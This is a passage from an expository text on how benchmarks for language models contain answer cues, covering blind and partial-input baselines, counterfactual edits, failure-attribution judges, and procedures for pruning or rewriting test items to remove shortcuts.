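In the footbridge tasks, for example, someone who reads the four proposals without the brief will notice that one deck stands three metres above the banks, another is level with them and a third floats. An engineer might guess that the river floods and choose the steel span for good reasons. As with the cardboard decoy, her answer would deserve credit in an engineering exam, but it wouldn't show that she understood this town's needs, because she never read them. A test may therefore still be flawed even when a model answers it by reasonably inferring the question.

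### Separating prior knowledge from learnable patterns

A prompted model's score reflects both general knowledge and the habits of the people who wrote the test. Brown and colleagues separate the two with a procedure they call the Test-set Stress-Test. They work on benchmarks with pictures or videos, so they withhold the picture or video and give the model only the question and any options. A model tested this way is called blind.

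They first score a blind language model, Qwen2-7B, without training, then train and score it on the test itself using five-fold cross-validation. The untrained score reflects knowledge the model could already use. The increase after training comes mainly from patterns it learned in the rest of the test. For multiple-choice items, the score is the average probability the model gives the right option, and for numerical items it depends on how close the answer is.

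| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, after training | GPT-4o, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 46.6 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | – |

The last column gives the share of multiple-choice items that GPT-4o, a larger model, answered correctly without the image. It isn't directly comparable with the other two columns, which use probabilities.

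Training added 18 points on VSI-Bench, where most questions are generated from templates. The model could learn, for example, that the answer to a counting question is usually "2". On MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with images, training added nothing by this measure, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when blind. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge that models acquired before the test.

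Larger versions of LLaVA-OneVision, a family of models that can process images, did better on MMMU without the image, as one would expect if they were answering from knowledge. On VSI-Bench, blind scores stayed about the same as the models grew.

Prompting alone isn't enough to detect shortcuts. The untrained Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar, a benchmark of questions chosen because they need the image, and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on that part of VSI-Bench, so the VSI-Bench questions contained much stronger patterns that the untrained model hadn't used.

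Such patterns matter even if no model trains on the test itself. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other scenes, and trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The model had learned patterns in how the questions were generated, which helped it almost as much without the video.

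The measured gains depend on how answers are scored. On MMMU, training raised the share of correct first choices by 5.4 points, although the average probability of the right option fell slightly. It would therefore be too strong to say that there was no gain, and a better detector might find more. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often replied with a word instead of a letter, and these replies received the same credit as a random guess. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain from 13 to 18 points, but part of that would only reflect the model learning to answer with a letter.

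Brown and colleagues also take a side in the dispute over flaws and skill, at least for tests of vision. They count anything that makes the image unnecessary as an exploitable shortcut, including ordinary knowledge such as the usual height of a refrigerator. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to measure what a model can see, but the remedy still depends on the kind of shortcut. The benchmark's maker can remove a pattern by varying the answers, but common knowledge requires different questions, such as ones about refrigerators of unusual height.

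The same comparison works when the question is missing. Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored 31 points above chance on MMLU-Pro, compared with 13 for prompting alone. The 18 points that training added are probably not all due to writing habits, because training can also teach a model to apply knowledge it already had, as may have happened on TruthfulQA.

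## Whether a solver that sees the task uses the cue

A solver that can pass a test without the question may still read the question when it has one. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, imagine a person who learns a task from examples with give-away cues. If she sees only part of each example, she has to rely on the cues, but with whole examples she may learn the task properly. Scores alone can't show which she did, so the tester has to change something in the item and see whether the answer changes.

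In the footbridge task, the tester could keep the four proposals unchanged and rewrite the brief so that the river never floods, small boats must pass underneath, and wheelchair users can't manage a ramp. The timber bridge is then the genuine solution, and the steel span, three metres above the banks, is a decoy. A solver that reads the brief will switch to the timber bridge, but one that relies on length will keep choosing the steel span because it is still the longest and most cautious proposal.

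Alternatively, she could keep the original brief and move the cue by adding twenty cautious words to the timber proposal and cutting the caveats from the steel one. The steel span is still the only bridge that works in a flood, so this time the solver that reads the brief should keep its answer, while the one that relies on length should switch.

### Changing the task around a fixed candidate

Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the context by hand. They first trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on SNLI. It reached 70% accuracy when trained on only the hypotheses and 91% when trained on both sentences. They then looked for test items likely to contain cues, and assumed these were the items that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. One author rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, and the other labelled the rewritten items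 without seeing the intended labels, as a check.

In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking an ox through a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

Of the 600 edited items, 300 come from SNLI, with 50 for each possible change of label. Given both sentences, RoBERTa was right on 90% of the items that changed from contradiction to entailment, but on only 42% of those that changed from neutral to entailment. For each of the other four changes, it was right on 76% to 78%. The remaining 300 items come from a related task, judging whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa was right on about 75% of these.

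RoBERTa averaged 73% on the edited SNLI items, well below its usual 91%. A model that ignored the premise would have given every edited item its old label, which was now wrong, so RoBERTa did not rely on the hypothesis alone, though it may still have relied on it partly. The cues may have caused some of the drop, but the edited premises may also have been harder to understand. Rewriting other premises without changing the label would have helped separate the two explanations.

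The title's "but they don't" is therefore too strong. Srikanth and Rudinger put it better in their conclusion, where they call partial-input baselines a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but not proof that it is.

Editing premises by hand is slow. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) instead replaced each premise with a random one from the same data set. Two unrelated sentences should be labelled neutral, so they took the items that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and measured the share whose label changed after the swap, which they call the model's attentiveness. They applied the same idea to paraphrases, reading comprehension and questions about images, using ten data sets in all.

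The method depends on the random pairs being unrelated. The researchers checked samples of 50 and found that the right answer had changed in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the data set. They dropped SNLI because the neutral label was correct for only 70% of its random pairs. SNLI's captions often mention a man or a woman, so two unrelated captions may seem to describe the same person and contradict each other.

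On MultiNLI, where the best hypothesis-only model scored 26 points above always guessing the most common label, attentiveness ranged from 47% to 82%, so many models kept a label that no longer made sense. On RTE, where the hypotheses reveal less about the label, attentiveness was at least 97%. But high partial-input scores didn't always go with low attentiveness. In reading comprehension, partial-input models scored 32 to 71 points above the baseline, yet models trained on the full input had an attentiveness above 95%.

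GPT-3's attentiveness on MultiNLI fell from 92.9% with no solved examples in its prompt to 62.0% with nine, while its ordinary accuracy improved. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the benchmark, but memorisation alone wouldn't explain why adding examples made it less attentive. The examples may instead have shown it which kinds of hypothesis go with which label.

High attentiveness is weaker evidence than success on hand-edited items, because a solver only has to notice that the two sentences are about different things. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could get a nearly perfect score just by counting shared words, since random pairs share few.

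Multiple-choice tests allow a stricter version. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) searches an existing test for pairs of questions that can share the same two options but have opposite answers. A solver that uses only the options must give the same answer to both questions, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50%. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) reports that none of the language models in that experiment ranked highly because of shortcuts in the options. Shortcuts may still have raised the models' scores.

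### Moving the cue while the answer stays the same

When testers move the cue instead, they can measure how much a solver depends on it. Suppose the tester writes two versions of 100 design tasks. The genuine proposal is the longest in one version, and a decoy is the longest in the other, but the right answer stays the same. Two solvers then get these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Solver | Right when the genuine proposal is longest | Right when a decoy is longest | Overall |
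|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| B | 98 of 100 | 62 of 100 | 80% |

The overall scores are equal, but solver B does 36 points worse when length points to a decoy than when it points to the genuine proposal. Every task appears in both versions, so this difference is the number of tasks that B gets right only when the cue points the right way, minus the number that it gets right only when the cue points the wrong way. If the second number is zero, B's answer depends on length in 36 of the 100 tasks. If the genuine proposal were always the longest, B would score 98% and look much better than A.

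The tester could also correct for the cue by averaging a solver's predictions over the two versions. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, prove that the best predictor that ignores a shortcut is a weighted average of this kind. But the right weights depend on the model's training data, and in general a tester can't work them out from the model and unlabelled test items.

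If she can't write two versions, she can sort existing items by whether the cue points to the right answer. This is weaker evidence because the two groups may also differ in difficulty. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) studies a cue based on word frequency. When a hypothesis follows from its premise, its main verb tends to be a more common word than the premise's main verb. Language models fine-tuned on inference data did poorly on items that reversed this pattern.

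Namjoo and colleagues built SurfaceFlipped-131 to reverse the cues in TruthfulQA. It has 131 questions about misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer. The true answers are plain statements of seven to ten words, without negations or hedges. The false ones have 13 to 18 words, open with a negation and contain one hedge. For a question about juice cleanses, the true answer is that healthy organs remove toxins continuously without special diets. The false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice" and adds that the liver "often cannot" cope alone. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the pairs, GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer was true, and the researchers checked every pair against sources.

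They used nine existing models to turn answers into lists of numbers, and trained a logistic regression on each model's numbers to tell true answers from false ones. They trained it on all 790 pairs of TruthfulQA, on random sets of 476 pairs, and on a cleaned set of 476 from which they had removed many of the pairs with the strongest cues. The table gives the share of SurfaceFlipped-131 pairs in which the classifier preferred the true answer:

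| Model behind the classifier | All 790 pairs | Random 476 | Cleaned 476 | p, all against cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% | below 0.001 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% | below 0.001 |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% | 0.008 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% | 0.011 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 68.7% | 0.210 |
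| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 44.4% | 63.4% | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 51.9% | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% | 0.845 |

The Llama classifier trained on all the pairs chose the false answer for 96 of the 131 questions, an accuracy of 26.7%. That is more than five standard deviations below the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier had apparently learned to prefer the style of TruthfulQA's true answers. Training on the cleaned set raised its accuracy to 45.0%. Training on random sets of the same size brought no such improvement, so the smaller number of examples doesn't explain the gain.

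Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly at the 0.05 level, but only the top three rows pass the threshold of about 0.0056 set by a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons. The researchers also tested the classifiers on 131 ordinary factual questions whose answers were written without regard to the cues. Cleaning made no significant difference on these questions for any of the nine, which suggests that it reduced their reliance on the cues without making them much better or worse at recognising true answers.

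This experiment shows that classifiers can learn the cues from TruthfulQA and be misled by them, but it may not test a solver that sees the task. Namjoo and colleagues describe the input as a text string and don't say that it included the question. A chatbot that has the question and hasn't trained on TruthfulQA's labels might behave differently.

The reversed cues are also exaggerated. TruthfulQA's true and false answers differ in length by less than one word on average, while here the false answers are four to ten words longer. Writing to this specification made some of the false answers awkward. GPT-5.4 judged that 40 of the 111 pairs written after a pilot no longer stated quite the same misconception as a plain version. The researchers kept those pairs because their labels were still correct, but the strange wording, as well as the cues, may have affected the scores.

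### Judges that look for an agent's mistake

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, moved a cue in tests of current language models. When an AI agent fails at a task, developers may ask a language model judge to read the record of the run and name the step where the agent went wrong. The steps are the candidates, and the rest of the record is the context. In one run, the agent says that it has accounted for a book and can now deliver it. The judge can tell this is the mistake because the previous step reports that the book wasn't in the drawer.

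The records come from Who&When Pro, a benchmark whose makers created failures by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step. Xu and Gao used 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays a text game, each 30 steps long. The agent writes down its reasoning up to and including the faulty step, but not after it. Choosing the last step with any reasoning, ignoring what the text says, therefore finds the error in 310 of the 311 runs. The wording is also a cue, since a classifier that scored each step without seeing the others found the error in all 311.

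To move the first of these cues, Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning, so that it continued to step 30 while the error stayed where it was. In one version they added the same generic sentence to every empty step. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a sentence for each step about the purpose of the agent's action, without being told where the error was. They gave the records to untrained judges and to two small models that they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, always testing on tasks outside the training data. They trained each small model twice, so its rows show two results:

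| Judge | Original record | Generic sentence added | Task-related reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 54.7% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 51.4% | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7%, 99.7% | 86.5%, 98.4% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 100.0%, 99.7% | 70.4%, 40.5% | 2.3%, 0.6% |

On the original records, the fine-tuned judges appear far better than GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. When task-related reasoning is added after the error, the smaller fine-tuned judge almost never finds the error. The added text could have made the records harder, but the untrained Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points. The classifier that reads one step at a time, and so cannot detect where the reasoning stops, lost 9.0 points. The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, so most of their losses must have another cause.

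Another control supports this. The researchers added the generic sentence to the steps before the error, so that the reasoning still ended at the faulty step. Neither of the fine-tuned judges tested this way lost any accuracy. Placing the same sentence after the error had lowered the smaller judge's accuracy by 59 points.

Xu and Gao also measured how often a judge follows the cue. They took the runs in which the judge had originally named the last step with reasoning, and counted how often its answer moved to step 30, the new last step. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 361 correct answers of this kind, and none moved to step 30 when the task-related reasoning was added. For the fine-tuned judges, the share never exceeded 8.4%. Their wrong answers were spread across various steps after the error, so they depended on the cue without simply choosing the last step with reasoning. Xu and Gao also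 report the change in accuracy because the follow rate alone would not have revealed this dependence.

On benchmarks where they didn't move any cues, they compared a judge with a simple predictor, one record at a time. Let G be the share of records that the judge gets right and the predictor gets wrong, and L the share for which the reverse is true. Records that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so

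judge's accuracy − predictor's accuracy = G − L.

On AFTraj, another benchmark of agent failures, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads only the words of the current turn were each right on 82 of 163 failures. Both were right on only 36 of the same failures, so each was right on 46 that the other got wrong. GPT-4.1 did better than the classifier on the agents' natural mistakes (54.5% against 20.0%) and worse on mistakes planted by the benchmark's makers (48.1% against 65.7%).

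Gains can be misleading without the losses. In 168 runs of an agent that works with videos, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors missed by a rule that always chooses the final step, but it missed 39 that the rule found, so it did worse overall. A large G suggests that the judge has some way of finding errors other than the cue. It doesn't show whether the judge also uses the cue where the cue works. An experiment that moves the cue could test that.

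### What an edit can miss

An edit may change more than the tester intended. Adding twenty cautious words to the timber proposal makes it longer, more hedged and perhaps more tedious, and a solver might respond to any of these changes. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), on how language models explain their answers, reports this problem in its own experiment. Moving a hint to another option changed both which option the hint named and whether it agreed with the answer the model had to explain, and the design couldn't separate the two effects. Rewriting the context carries a similar risk. If the new brief mentions timber, the solver might choose the timber bridge because of the shared word.

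Solvers also sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the cue, so the tester needs to know how often this happens. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models with hints that attribute a wrong option to some source. It also gives each model a version of the question with neutral filler in place of the hint. Switching to the wrong option counts as evidence that the hint had an effect only to the extent that it happens more often with the hint than with the filler.

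When two cues point to the same answer, changing one may have no effect because the other remains. Xu and Gao had DeepSeek V4 Pro reword the faulty step, and the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and the fine-tuned judges hardly changed. But the reasoning still stopped at the faulty step, so the fine-tuned judges could have relied on that. The rewording also left most of the wording cue in place, since the classifier that reads one step at a time still found 273 of 285 errors. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B may well have learned the wording cue. After the researchers filled in the missing reasoning, it still found at least 64% of the errors, while the version without fine-tuning found 47% on the same records. To find out whether this difference comes from wording or from an ability to check one step against another, they would have to change both cues at once.

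A result also applies only to the solver tested. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy barely changed when the reasoning continued past the error. After training on about 250 labelled runs from the same benchmark, the same change cut its accuracy by about a third. A tester who had found that the original model didn't use the cue would need to repeat the experiment on the fine-tuned one, even though the two share nearly all of their training.

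## Removing the cues and testing again

A tester who finds a cue can delete the tasks that contain it or change how she writes the candidates. Either repair may miss other cues or create new ones, so she should check it by training a new detector on the repaired test.

### Deleting pairs until the detector fails

Namjoo and colleagues cleaned TruthfulQA with a deletion procedure they call Audit-Prune. They wanted to keep as many pairs of answers as possible while holding the AUC of the six-feature classifier at or below a chosen threshold. Trying every possible set of pairs would take far too long, so the procedure deletes one pair at a time.

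It starts by fitting the classifier to all 790 pairs and scoring each pair by how strongly it reinforces the cues. For each feature, it measures how far the true answer is above or below the false one, in standard deviations. If this difference has the same direction as the average difference across the benchmark, the feature adds

|classifier's weight for the feature| × |difference|

to the pair's score. Otherwise it adds nothing. Suppose true answers usually contain more negations and more words, and the classifier's weights for these features are 0.7 and 0.1. If a true answer is 2 standard deviations above its false partner in negations and 0.5 above it in words, the pair scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.45. If the true answer were the shorter one, the pair would score 1.4.

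The procedure deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, rescores the remaining pairs and measures the AUC again by cross-validation. It repeats this until the AUC reaches the threshold. Then it goes through the deleted pairs repeatedly, restoring any that keep the AUC within the threshold, until a full pass restores none.

With a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune deleted 403 pairs and restored 89, which left 476. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528 and accuracy from 68.9% to 52.2%. Random sets of 476 pairs still had an average AUC of 0.715, so the smaller size of the cleaned set doesn't explain the fall.

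Refitting after each deletion was essential. When the researchers scored the pairs only once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. This is probably because the fixed order keeps deleting pairs with extra negations in the true answer even after negations are balanced between true and false answers. Negation then becomes a cue for the false answers, and a refitted classifier can use that cue just as well.

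Even with refitting, the procedure doesn't always find the largest set that meets the threshold. It kept 536 pairs at a threshold of 0.56 but only 497 at the looser threshold of 0.57, which the set of 536 would also have met.

Deleting pairs also changed the mix of topics. The cleaned set, TruthfulQA-476, keeps 78 of the 100 pairs in the general misconceptions category, but only 3 of the 16 on nutrition and 1 of the 10 on politics. This leaves too few nutrition and politics pairs to compare models on those topics.

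Fourteen openly available models rank in much the same order on the cleaned set as on the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Fifty random sets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them were below 0.915, so cleaning disturbed the ranking a little more than random deletion usually does. But a stable ranking isn't evidence that the cues are gone. Other researchers had picked a small sample of TruthfulQA to reproduce models' scores on the whole benchmark, and the 95 usable pairs in it still had an AUC of 0.702.

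### Testing the cleaned set with other detectors

The AUC of 0.528 is weak evidence of how other detectors would perform, because Audit-Prune used that measure to choose the pairs. An independent test needs a detector that wasn't used in the cleaning, such as the trained Qwen3-4B that picked the true answer in 83% of pairs on the full benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues don't report a stronger detector's score on the cleaned set, and they acknowledge that richer features may reveal more cues.

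They do compare Audit-Prune with AFLite, an older method that repeatedly deletes the items a group of simple classifiers predicts most reliably. In their version, the classifiers take each answer as a list of numbers from a language model. With AFLite's set at 476 pairs, the six-feature classifier had an AUC of 0.603. This comparison favors Audit-Prune, since only Audit-Prune targets those six features. Scoring both sets with classifiers like AFLite's would show whether Audit-Prune leaves cues that AFLite removes.

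Some evidence suggests that a little of the original cue remains. After training on the cleaned set, the six-feature classifier still chose the false answer in all 131 pairs of SurfaceFlipped-131, the set with reversed cues. The cues in that set are so strong and uniform that even a slight bias toward TruthfulQA's style could produce this result. The result therefore indicates the direction of the remaining cue but not its size.

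A score from Qwen3-4B would be hard to interpret on its own, because the model can recognise some true answers from knowledge. The tester could therefore train and score one copy on the cleaned pairs and another on a random set of 476 pairs. If the two sets were equally difficult, any drop in accuracy on the cleaned pairs would measure how much the classifier had depended on the cues that Audit-Prune removed. If there were no drop, the classifier must have been using knowledge or other cues.

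### Deleting questions that a blind model can answer

Brown and colleagues developed a similar procedure, Iterative Bias Pruning, for tests with images or videos. It uses the detector from their Test-set Stress-Test, which never receives the image or video, to score how predictable each question's answer is. It deletes a batch of the questions with the most predictable answers and retrains the detector on the rest before choosing the next batch. It stops after a set number of deletions, or earlier if no remaining question scores above a threshold. Unlike Audit-Prune, it doesn't restore anything it has deleted.

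They also cleaned VSI-Bench by hand, writing filters for each question type to delete questions with predictable answers, such as those about an object whose size is close to the average for its category. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%), and they released the rest as VSI-Bench-Debiased.

They tested the result on the version of LLaVA-Video-7B that had trained on 10,000 questions from the benchmark's templates. Its score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The benefit of seeing the video therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. The table compares this with Iterative Bias Pruning and with deleting questions at random:

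| Method | Questions deleted | Benefit of the video | Benefit after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 12.4 | – |
| Iterative, multiple-choice and numerical questions ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Iterative, same share of each question type | 54.0% | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Iterative, same shares as the hand-written filters | 54.0% | 14.5, 14.7 | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

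Deleting questions at random made almost no difference, so the increase in the benefit depends on which questions the method deletes. A change in the mix of question types can't explain the whole increase, because the benefit also grew when the iterative method deleted the same share of each type.

The second row shows why a fall in the detector's score isn't enough to show that the deletions worked. As deletion went from 200 questions to 1,000, the detector's average score on the remaining multiple-choice questions fell from 0.337 to 0.270, but the solver's benefit from the video was the same at the end as at the start. Some of the fall in the detector's score is automatic, since the procedure deletes the questions with the highest scores.

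The hand-written filters also changed the test's mix of easy and harder questions. They deleted 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, leaving 54 medium and 212 easy questions. A solver's overall score now depends more on the easy questions, so it can't be compared directly with a score on the original test. Brown and colleagues therefore present VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate test, not a replacement.

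Brown and colleagues didn't rerun their detector on the refined version. The drop to 32.0 shows that the patterns LLaVA-Video-7B had learned from the original templates became less useful, but not whether the filters created new ones. For example, since the filters deleted objects of typical size, a detector trained on the remaining questions might learn to avoid answers near the average size. Brown and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend testing any refined version again before release.

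The choice of detector also affects which questions are deleted. When Brown and colleagues had a language model and a random forest each pick 200 questions to delete, only about 19 questions were on both lists. A test cleaned with one detector could therefore remain easy for the other.

### Filters that defeat only one detector

Test makers used classifiers to choose decoys before these procedures existed. SWAG (2018) and HellaSwag (2019), which ask for the most plausible continuation of a passage, both used adversarial filtering. A language model wrote wrong continuations, a classifier tried to identify them, and the makers replaced those it identified easily. The WinoGrande test later used AFLite, an adaptation of this method that discards whole items instead of writing new decoys.

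Adversarial filtering didn't stop later models from exploiting cues in HellaSwag. Chandak and colleagues cite work in which prompted models chose the right continuation up to 70% of the time without the passage, against 25% by chance. The same work introduced GoldenSwag, a corrected subset on which prompted models score lower without the passage than they do on the full HellaSwag.

Chandak and colleagues then trained a classifier on the continuations alone. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, the corrected set. The prompted models had become worse at finding the right continuation on GoldenSwag, but the trained classifier made about half as many errors there as on HellaSwag. The researchers don't establish why. Differences in training data could account for some of the six-point increase, but a score of 93% shows that the right continuations are still easy to tell from the decoys.

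Filtering can stop one detector from exploiting a cue while leaving the cue usable by another. In an invented set of 200 footbridge-style tasks with four proposals each, the genuine proposal is the longest in 80. A solver that always picks the longest is right 40% of the time, compared with 25% from guessing. The tester deletes those 80 tasks, and the solver's score drops to zero. But now the longest proposal is always a decoy, so a trained classifier can learn to rule it out, guess among the other three, and be right 33% of the time.

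She should have deleted only 40 of the 80 tasks. The longest proposal would then be genuine in 40 of the remaining 160, or a quarter, so length would no longer help identify the genuine one. A filter that deletes every item a blind model gets right also deletes the items it guessed correctly by luck, which pushes the model's score below chance. Audit-Prune avoids this mistake by stopping when the score is near chance.

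MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with ten options per question, used the riskier kind of filter. Brown and colleagues note that its makers began by removing questions that language models answered correctly without the image. Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier still scored 51% on it when given only the answer options, compared with 10% by chance. They pooled two versions of the benchmark, so the score may be too high if the same options appeared in both the training and test halves.

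Deleting tasks works poorly when nearly all of them have the same cue. If the genuine proposal is longer than its decoy in 190 of 200 two-option tasks and shorter in ten, balancing length by deletion leaves only about 20 tasks. The tester would do better to change how she produces the candidates.

### One author and one style

She could have the same person or model write the genuine solutions and the decoys. The detector then couldn't use a difference in authorship, but it could still recognise whether the author was trying to write a genuine solution or a decoy. GPT-4's true and false sentences about photo captions are an extreme example.

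Namjoo and colleagues found a milder cue in Natural-131, their control set of ordinary factual questions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a true and a false answer to each question in a single response, with instructions not to think about negation, hedging or length. They also excluded yes-or-no questions, because true answers to questions about misconceptions often begin with a negation. The six-feature classifier still scored the true answer higher in 59.5% of pairs when trained on the full TruthfulQA, and in 67.9% when trained on TruthfulQA-476.

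The cleaned set gave the better result, which seems odd. Perhaps TruthfulQA's strong negation cue doesn't carry over to ordinary questions, and the classifier relied more on other features when that cue was weaker. With only 131 pairs, the size of the improvement is uncertain. But 67.9% is about four standard deviations above chance, so the true and false answers in Natural-131 must differ in form, even though one model wrote them all and had instructions to ignore form.

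Another repair is to have one author rewrite every candidate in the same style without knowing which are decoys. The author must rewrite the genuine solutions too, or the new style will mark the decoys. Rewriting doesn't remove cues in the ideas themselves, and it may not completely hide who wrote the original.

Rewriting can also change what an answer claims. When Namjoo and colleagues had Claude write false answers in the style of true ones for SurfaceFlipped-131, many in the first batch accidentally became true. For example, a false answer to whether ostriches bury their heads in sand must say that they do. One that opens with "There is no head-burying behavior" is correct. Another rewrite changed the claim that Napoleon was extremely short to one that he was probably under five feet tall, which is a different decoy and perhaps easier to reject. The researchers prefer deletion partly because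 it keeps original pairs whose labels someone has already checked.

*Truth over Tricks* uses rewriting to change the training of misinformation detectors rather than the test. It adds paraphrases and factual summaries written by a language model to the training, so that the detectors rely less on shortcuts. This may help those detectors, but the original cues would remain in the test for any other solver.

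### Asking for decoys of the same form

The tester could instead ask from the start for decoys that match the genuine solutions in length, tone and level of detail, but this controls only the features someone thought to list. TruthfulQA, for example, matched length but not negation.

Guo and colleagues repeatedly revise decoys to remove superficial shortcuts, so that a model in training can't earn rewards by eliminating weak options. Their procedure, Iterative Distractor Curation, keeps the question and the right answer fixed and changes only the decoys, which the model in training can write itself. Training with the revised decoys instead of the originals raised Qwen2-7B's average accuracy on four medical tests from 39.4% to 42.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 48.6% to 51.9%.

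These gains suggest that the revised decoys were better for training, but they don't show that the decoys match the right answers in form. Because the right answers stay the same, decoys written by a model may also come from a different writer than the right answers. An answer-only classifier trained on the revised options would directly test for both problems.

### A second context for every candidate

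The repairs so far try to make genuine solutions and decoys look alike. Context pairing instead keeps the same candidates and changes the brief so that a different candidate is right. Suppose a test offers the same two proposals for both the original footbridge brief, where the steel span is genuine, and the rewritten brief, where the timber bridge is. A solver that always picks the longer proposal will be right once and wrong once.

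If each text occurs equally often as a genuine solution and as a decoy, no detector that receives only the candidates can beat chance, because the total variation distance between solutions and decoys is zero. This works for every cue in the candidates, including those nobody has noticed. With four proposals, the tester would need four briefs, each making a different proposal the right one. VQA 2.0's paired images and the balanced version of the test on argument warrants use the same principle.

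Pairing also excludes candidates that are bad in any context, such as the cardboard footbridge. This makes the test harder to write, because every decoy has to be a good solution to some other realistic task.

When checking a paired test, the tester has to keep all the briefs for a set of proposals in the same fold. Otherwise a classifier that memorises the right proposal for one brief will choose it again for the other and score below chance.

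Pairing leaves cues in the relation between the brief and the candidates, such as shared words. It can also create a cue if the second set of briefs is written later or by a different author. Suppose the longer proposal is genuine for all the original briefs and the shorter one for all the new briefs. A solver that can tell old briefs from new ones by their style could then choose by length and be right every time without understanding the briefs. A detector that receives only the proposals would still score exactly 50%, and so would one that receives only the briefs and picks between shuffled options.

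The tester could look for this cue by giving a detector the proposals and a few facts about the brief that shouldn't matter, such as its length and author. To prevent the cue, the same author could write both briefs for each set, and the longer proposal could be the genuine one for half of the first briefs and half of the second.

Finally, she could remove the candidates altogether, as Chandak and colleagues recommend, and have a second model compare the solver's written answer with a reference answer. On the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, this method agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check of the written answers (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), even when the second model was small. Agreement between multiple-choice scoring and the same check was only 0.26, mostly because multiple choice gave credit to models that couldn't produce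 the right answer.

This method needs questions specific enough to have one right answer, apart from differences in wording. A town's brief might have a dozen good solutions that look nothing like the steel span. A grader would then have to judge each proposal against the brief, which requires the same ability the test was supposed to measure in the solver.
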